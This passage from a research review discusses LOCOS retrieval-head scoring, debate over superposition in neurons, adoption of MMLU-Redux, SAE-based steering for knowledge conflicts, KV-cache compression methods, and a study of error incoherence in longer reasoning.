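Here $a_j$ is how strongly the head attends to that position and $v_j$ is the information it reads there. The matrix $W$ turns this into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, and $u$ is the direction that raises the score of the correct token. In the paper's illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but writes nothing useful, so $\phi$ is about 0. Another gives it a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3 to "Yuki", so a method based only on attention would choose the wrong head.

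Some heads push towards the answer wherever they read. To discount them, LOCOS subtracts the contribution of an average stretch of the surrounding text. If the needle has $n$ tokens out of $N$, the score is

$$S = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{needle}} \phi_j,$$

averaged over many questions. In another of the paper's illustrations, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 between them. An average stretch of 12 tokens outside the needle then contributes only 0.23, and the head scores about 4.5.

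To test whether the heads matter, Gema, Alex and Minervini disabled them and asked the models 800 new questions from NoLiMa, a test whose answers require inference. They disabled each head by replacing the vector that directs its attention with an average one, so that its attention was no longer directed at anything in particular. In Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads cut ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by Wu's method cut it to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference.

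With the same heads disabled, the model could still name the country a city belongs to, answer well-known factual questions and do simple sums about as well as before, which suggests that it scored zero for some reason other than being broken. The test could also be circular, because LOCOS picks heads that push towards the right answer and removing them was bound to lower that answer's score. The researchers therefore also disabled heads that push towards the answer mainly from outside the needle, and this had little effect.

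In a further control, the researchers kept the comparison between the needle and the rest of the text but used attention alone, ignoring what each head writes. Disabling 50 heads chosen this way in Qwen3-8B lowered ROUGE-L to 0.148. About half of the improvement over Wu's method therefore does not come from the writing term, the paper's main idea.

In Gemma-3-27B, the simpler score based on attention alone outperformed LOCOS. Disabling 20 heads chosen by attention lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads chosen by LOCOS, possibly because LOCOS measures a head's direct effect on the answer and ignores how later layers transform it. A correction for this closed much of the gap when many heads were disabled but did worse when only a few were, so the exception remains unexplained. LOCOS was ahead or about level in the other five models, which makes it the more dependable choice,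 though not the better one for every model.

These results suggest that DeCoRe's masked model may be less damaged than intended. If the heads that infer answers still work, the masked model can give the right answer to a question that needs inference, and the contrast will do little to favour that answer. This hardly matters on NQ-Swap, because the model only has to copy a name.

LOCOS heads might help DeCoRe with harder questions. On MuSiQue, where a model has to combine facts from several paragraphs, disabling them cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. In both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1, however, disabling Wu's heads lowered accuracy more. DeCoRe with Wu's heads had also raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MuSiQue from 69.8% to 74.5% when the model could read the paragraphs and reason step by step. The LOCOS paper lists decoding methods like DeCoRe as a possible use, and rerunning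 DeCoRe with each set of heads would show whether LOCOS heads improve it.

### Whether activations mix concepts

SpARE is based on the view, close to standard in 2024, that a model's raw activations mix unrelated concepts and that researchers need something like an SAE to separate them. The usual explanation for this mixing is *superposition*, in which a network has more concepts to represent than it has units, so it uses the same units for several concepts.

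Several researchers disputed this in 2026, at least for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

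*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides more specific evidence by examining what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to another about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

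The question is not settled even for neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, accepts that some neurons mix concepts. It also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on added error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, there may be too many at work for anyone to follow.

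None of this directly contradicts SpARE, which edits the residual stream, not the neurons. All layers write into the same stream, and a model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' contributions have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. However, Zhao and colleagues also described MLP activations as mixed, and that part of their argument now looks weaker.

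*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises a separate problem for steering in general. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks depending on its strength, and found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. SpARE adds several feature directions and scales the total by $\alpha$, so the meaning of each feature on its own does not reliably predict the effect of the whole edit. The measured change in answers is much better evidence that SpARE works than any label on its features.

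SpARE's success does not prove that an SAE is necessary either. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that individual neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. They did not test neurons on SpARE's task, but SpARE's selection procedure would work just as well on neurons, and it would be easy to compare neurons with SAE features on NQ-Swap.

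## How others have used the group's work

Other researchers mostly use the Edinburgh group's work as a tool or a baseline, running its datasets or testing their own methods against it. This shows that they think the work is worth their time, though they may not agree with its conclusions. It is stronger evidence of influence than a citation, which may show only that someone knows a paper exists, but weaker than a change in what others do, such as dropping a benchmark because a paper persuaded them it was faulty.

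### MMLU-Redux as a standard exam

Developers quickly adopted MMLU-Redux, the re-checked sample of MMLU. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), where V3 came first among seven models with 89.1%. Llama 3.1 405B beat V3 on the original MMLU, 88.6% to 88.5%, but came fourth on MMLU-Redux with 86.2%. Errors in MMLU's answer key may explain some of that drop, but DeepSeek also worded its prompts differently for the two exams.

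*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives results for three base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and SimpleQA Verified consists of short factual questions.

| Exam | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |

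V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4-Flash, but their scores differ by only 1.4 points on MMLU-Redux, compared with 25 points on SimpleQA Verified. MMLU-Redux corrects errors in MMLU without making it harder, and it is now little help in determining which of two strong models knows more.

By September 2026, DeepSeek had dropped both MMLU and MMLU-Redux from its comparison of base models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. The new model scores 93.0% on GSM8K, so high scores cannot be DeepSeek's only reason for dropping a test.

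MMLU-Redux can still help to check that a change to a model hasn't made it worse. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Audex, an NVIDIA model made by adding audio to a text model. Audex scored 86.4% on MMLU-Redux and the original model scored 86.3%, a difference of three answers on 3,000 questions. But Audex lost about a point on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, so MMLU-Redux may be too easy to detect a small loss.

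The same comparison includes figures from the official reports on Alibaba's Qwen models, such as 93.3% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. How close that is to the maximum depends on how Alibaba handled the exam's flawed questions, which make up more than 9% of the sample. A perfect model would score 100% if those questions were dropped, but 93% could be close to the limit if they were kept with their original answers.

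Not all developers give these details. An appendix to the Audex paper specifies the earlier, 30-subject version and one answer per question. The benchmark list and results table in *DeepSeek-V4* give the scoring rule and the number of worked examples in the prompt, but not the version or the treatment of flawed questions. Scores from different developers are therefore hard to compare, even though the dataset was meant to make scores more trustworthy.

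Academic researchers also use MMLU-Redux. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used MMLU and the 30-subject version of MMLU-Redux to test whether telling a model to answer as an expert improves its answers. For Llama 3 8B, an English expert prompt raised the MMLU score from 61.1% to 61.8% but lowered the MMLU-Redux score from 53.9% to 52.4%. The two exams cover different subjects, so MMLU-Redux's corrections may not explain the difference. MMLU-Redux still separated the smaller models well. Without the expert prompt, Qwen3 scored 75.6% with 4 billion parameters and 83.4% with 32 billion.

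Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Memes in LLMs*, ran 28 models, some with more than one style of prompt, and compared which models got each question right. On MMLU-Redux, most questions had very similar patterns of success and failure, and only a small fraction were distinctive. This is partly because scores were high, and any two questions that nearly every model gets right will have similar patterns. A much shorter exam of only the distinctive questions might separate models almost as well.

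Some evaluators still use the original MMLU by default. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, looked at the tests in four well-known model papers and found MMLU-Redux only in Qwen3's, though one of the others, DeepSeekMoE, came out before MMLU-Redux. For their own evaluation, they chose the most popular test in each category, which for general knowledge was MMLU. MMLU-Redux has become a common tool, but its main finding, that MMLU contains errors, has only partly changed practice. DeepSeek reported MMLU-Redux alongside MMLU, then dropped both.

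### A successor to SpARE

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, build directly on SpARE, the group's method for steering a model to rely on either a passage or its own memory. Like SpARE, their method uses mutual information to find SAE features that predict which source the model will follow. They also test it on NQ-Swap and Macnoise.

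Critics of SpARE say it edits too many features, sometimes more than 50 in one layer. When they boosted features one at a time in Gemma 2 9B, some single features worked better than SpARE's whole set. SpARE selects features by mutual information, which measures how well a feature predicts the model's choice, not whether the feature causes that choice. One influential feature may activate several others, which then also predict the choice but have little effect of their own.

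To find the influential features, Zhang and colleagues boost each candidate and record the five features whose activation rises most in that layer and in each later one. They draw an arrow from the boosted feature to each of the five. Suppose boosting A, B or C raises D, while only D raises E. D has three incoming arrows and E has one, so D is more likely to be a feature through which the others act. They rank features by their number of incoming arrows, find the layer where a top-ranked feature has the strongest effect, and edit the top-ranked features in that layer and earlier ones. In Gemma 2 9B, this left only eight features to edit.

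The researchers tested the methods on questions where the unsteered model had ignored the passage, so the starting scores were close to zero. The figures are percentages of answers that followed the passage after steering:

| Dataset and model | Context-aware decoding | SpARE | Key Path Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B | 8.2 | 68.8 | 72.8 |
| NQ-Swap, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.7 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
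| NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | 11.5 | 69.5 | 79.3 |
| Macnoise, Llama 3 8B | 16.8 | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| Macnoise, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.8 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| Macnoise, Gemma 2 9B | 17.0 | 43.0 | 75.8 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 18% over SpARE. This is a relative increase, as the average score rose about ten points, from 56.7% to 66.8%. More than half of the gain comes from Gemma on Macnoise, where they say SpARE was editing the wrong layers. Without that case, the average gain is 5.6 points.

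The comparison is also good evidence for SpARE, which came second in all six cases. Prompting with examples never got above 23%, though it had nearly matched SpARE on NQ-Swap in Zhao and colleagues' tests. On questions where a model has already ignored the passage, editing its internal state seems to work much better than showing it examples.

SpARE did worse in a test of side effects. On questions with no conflict, where the models had followed the passage at least 99% of the time, SpARE reduced accuracy to between 77% and 95%, while the new method kept it at 95% or above. Leaving SpARE on all the time would therefore make a model get some questions wrong that it would otherwise get right. Steering only when a probe detects a conflict might help.

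Zhang and colleagues' method adds a fixed amount of each feature, whatever its current activation. A fixed edit barely worked for Zhao and colleagues but works here, so adjusting the edit to each question may matter less when the features are well chosen and the edit is strong. Zhang and colleagues steered only towards the passage, so their results don't cover the harder task of steering towards memory. Their method also needs SAEs for consecutive layers, and they found no suitable ones for models of 70 billion parameters or more.

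Zhang and colleagues did not include DeCoRe in this comparison. They used context-aware decoding to represent contrastive methods, and its low scores are weak evidence about how well DeCoRe performs, because DeCoRe works differently. The closest thing to a successor to DeCoRe is LOCOS, the newer test for retrieval heads, but it also comes from the Edinburgh group, so it does not show outside influence.

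### Shrinking the KV cache

The group's work on the KV cache is mainly about efficiency, not hallucination, but it has some bearing on faithfulness because a model can't use a part of a document that it has discarded.

For every token it reads, each attention head stores two vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. When the model writes the next token, the head compares a new vector, the query $q$, with all the keys. The attention it gives to token $i$ is

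$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. The head then adds up the values, weighted by attention. The cache grows with every token and can fill a processor's memory.

*A Simple and Effective $L_2$ Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression* (Devoto, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that saves memory by discarding the keys with the largest $L_2$ norm (the length of the vector). Keys with a small norm tend to receive high attention, so the method can estimate which tokens will get little attention before future queries are available.

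This is surprising, because a longer key gets a higher score if it points the same way as the query. If it points away from the query, though, extra length lowers its score. Here is an invented example with four two-dimensional keys, leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$:

| Key | Norm | Attention when $q=(2,0)$ | Attention when $q=(0,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A=(1,0)$ | 1.0 | 86.5% | 1% |
| $B=(0,1.5)$ | 1.5 | 11.7% | 15% |
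| $C=(-1,2)$ | 2.2 | 1.6% | 42% |
| $D=(-2,2)$ | 2.8 | 0.2% | 42% |

Discarding the two longest keys halves the cache. This loses less than 2% of the attention with the first query but 84% with the second. The rule works only if most queries resemble the first.

In real models, the short keys often belong to tokens such as the start-of-text marker and full stops, and have a few very active dimensions that apparently attract many different queries. When Devoto and colleagues set those dimensions to zero, the attention pattern changed markedly, while zeroing random dimensions did not have the same effect. The researchers do not have a full theoretical explanation.

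They tested the rule on a version of Llama 2 7B adapted for long texts. With half the cache removed, the model found a fact hidden in a long document 99% of the time. In an easier test, it found a passkey every time with 90% of the cache removed. When they kept the keys with the largest norms instead, accuracy fell to almost zero. In the first two layers, a key's norm is only weakly related to the attention it receives, so the method does not compress those layers by default. The largest model they tested had eight billion parameters.

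NVIDIA's *kvpress*, a software library for comparing compression methods, includes the rule under the name KnormPress. It also includes Q-Filters, a later method by the same four researchers with Nathan Godey and others, which estimates attention from the main direction of the query vectors. This use isn't entirely independent, because Devoto submitted 10 of the library's first 108 proposed code changes.

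Devoto went on to develop a different method with two NVIDIA researchers. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, estimate what future queries will look like instead of relying on the keys alone. They treat queries as roughly normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ (how the queries vary around the mean). The expected score of a key, before dividing by the total, is then

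$$\hat z_i = \exp\left(\frac{\mu\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d} + \frac{k_i^{\top}\Sigma k_i}{2d}\right).$$

The first term is high if the key matches the average query. The second term rises if queries vary a lot in the key's direction, so it would partly protect keys $C$ and $D$ in the example if queries like $(0,2)$ were common. The method also accounts for the size of each token's value, since a token can get a lot of attention and still add little to the output.

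Expected Attention did much better than the norm rule on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that models solve with long written reasoning. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 57% with its full cache. With a cache a quarter of that size, it scored 53% using Expected Attention and 32% using the norm rule. At a twelfth of the size, the scores were 49% and 12%. The norm rule did worst of the four methods at every level of compression on all three models, behind even StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. The rule's performance at finding one hidden fact was evidently a poor guide to its performance on long reasoning.

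Expected Attention isn't always the best method. On Ruler, a set of long-document tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.6% when Expected Attention removed 90% of its cache, and 61.1% when a rival method that compares keys with one another removed the same share. Users also have to choose how much of the cache to discard. Devoto and colleagues describe kvpress as a research tool, not an engine for running models in production, so including a method in it does not show that any chatbot uses that method.

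Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems*, an NVIDIA research blog post from June, that these compression methods are difficult to put into production. One reason they give is that many methods need past attention scores, which FlashAttention, the standard fast way to compute attention, doesn't save. The norm rule and Expected Attention don't need those scores, so they avoid this problem.

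Their other objection applies to any method that keeps discarding tokens while a model writes. Production systems store the cache in blocks of about 16 tokens and can free a block only when it is empty. In their example, a method discards 14,400 of 16,000 tokens, but the remaining 1,600 are spread over about 1,000 blocks, so they conclude that the system recovers almost no memory. That is a little too pessimistic if the remaining tokens are scattered at random, because the chance that all 16 tokens in a block are gone is $0.9^{16}$, so the system would recover about 18% of its memory after discarding 90% of the tokens.

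Mao and colleagues propose their own method, TriAttention, as the solution. It scores tokens without using past attention and regularly moves the tokens it keeps together to free whole blocks. The objection about blocks does not depend on whether TriAttention is the best solution, and a similar regrouping step could probably be added to the norm rule.

Developers who train their own models can also make the cache smaller from the start. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shares stored keys and values between layers and keeps most of them in a four-bit format. Methods like the norm rule remain useful for people who want to run an existing model without retraining it.

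Two later theoretical papers, *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) and *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026), cite Expected Attention, and the first also cites the norm paper. These citations show that researchers in the field know the work, but they are much weaker evidence of its value than the head-to-head tests.

### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

The main follow-up to the test-time compute study, which found tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy, comes from some of the same researchers. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, from 2026, Alexander Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked whether a model that fails makes the same mistake each time or a different one. They divided the error over repeated attempts into bias, which stays the same, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They call the share due to variance *incoherence*:

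$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

Suppose the right answer is 2. A model that answers 3 four times has a squared bias of 1 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0%. A model that answers 1, 3, 1 and 3 averages 2 but is wrong every time. Its variance is 1 and its incoherence is 100%.

Across the tasks and models tested, errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning or acting. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less coherent. The earlier study measured accuracy, which can't distinguish a model that is consistently misled by an irrelevant number from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. The difference matters because averaging or voting over several attempts can reduce variance but can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

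Developers now let users control how much a model reasons, but this is not clear evidence that the study influenced them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* accepts an effort setting from 1 to 100, which DeepSeek explains by the trade-off between cost and quality. The setting would make it easy to repeat the study's controlled experiment on a 2026 model by asking the same fruit-counting questions at each level and checking whether accuracy falls as effort increases.
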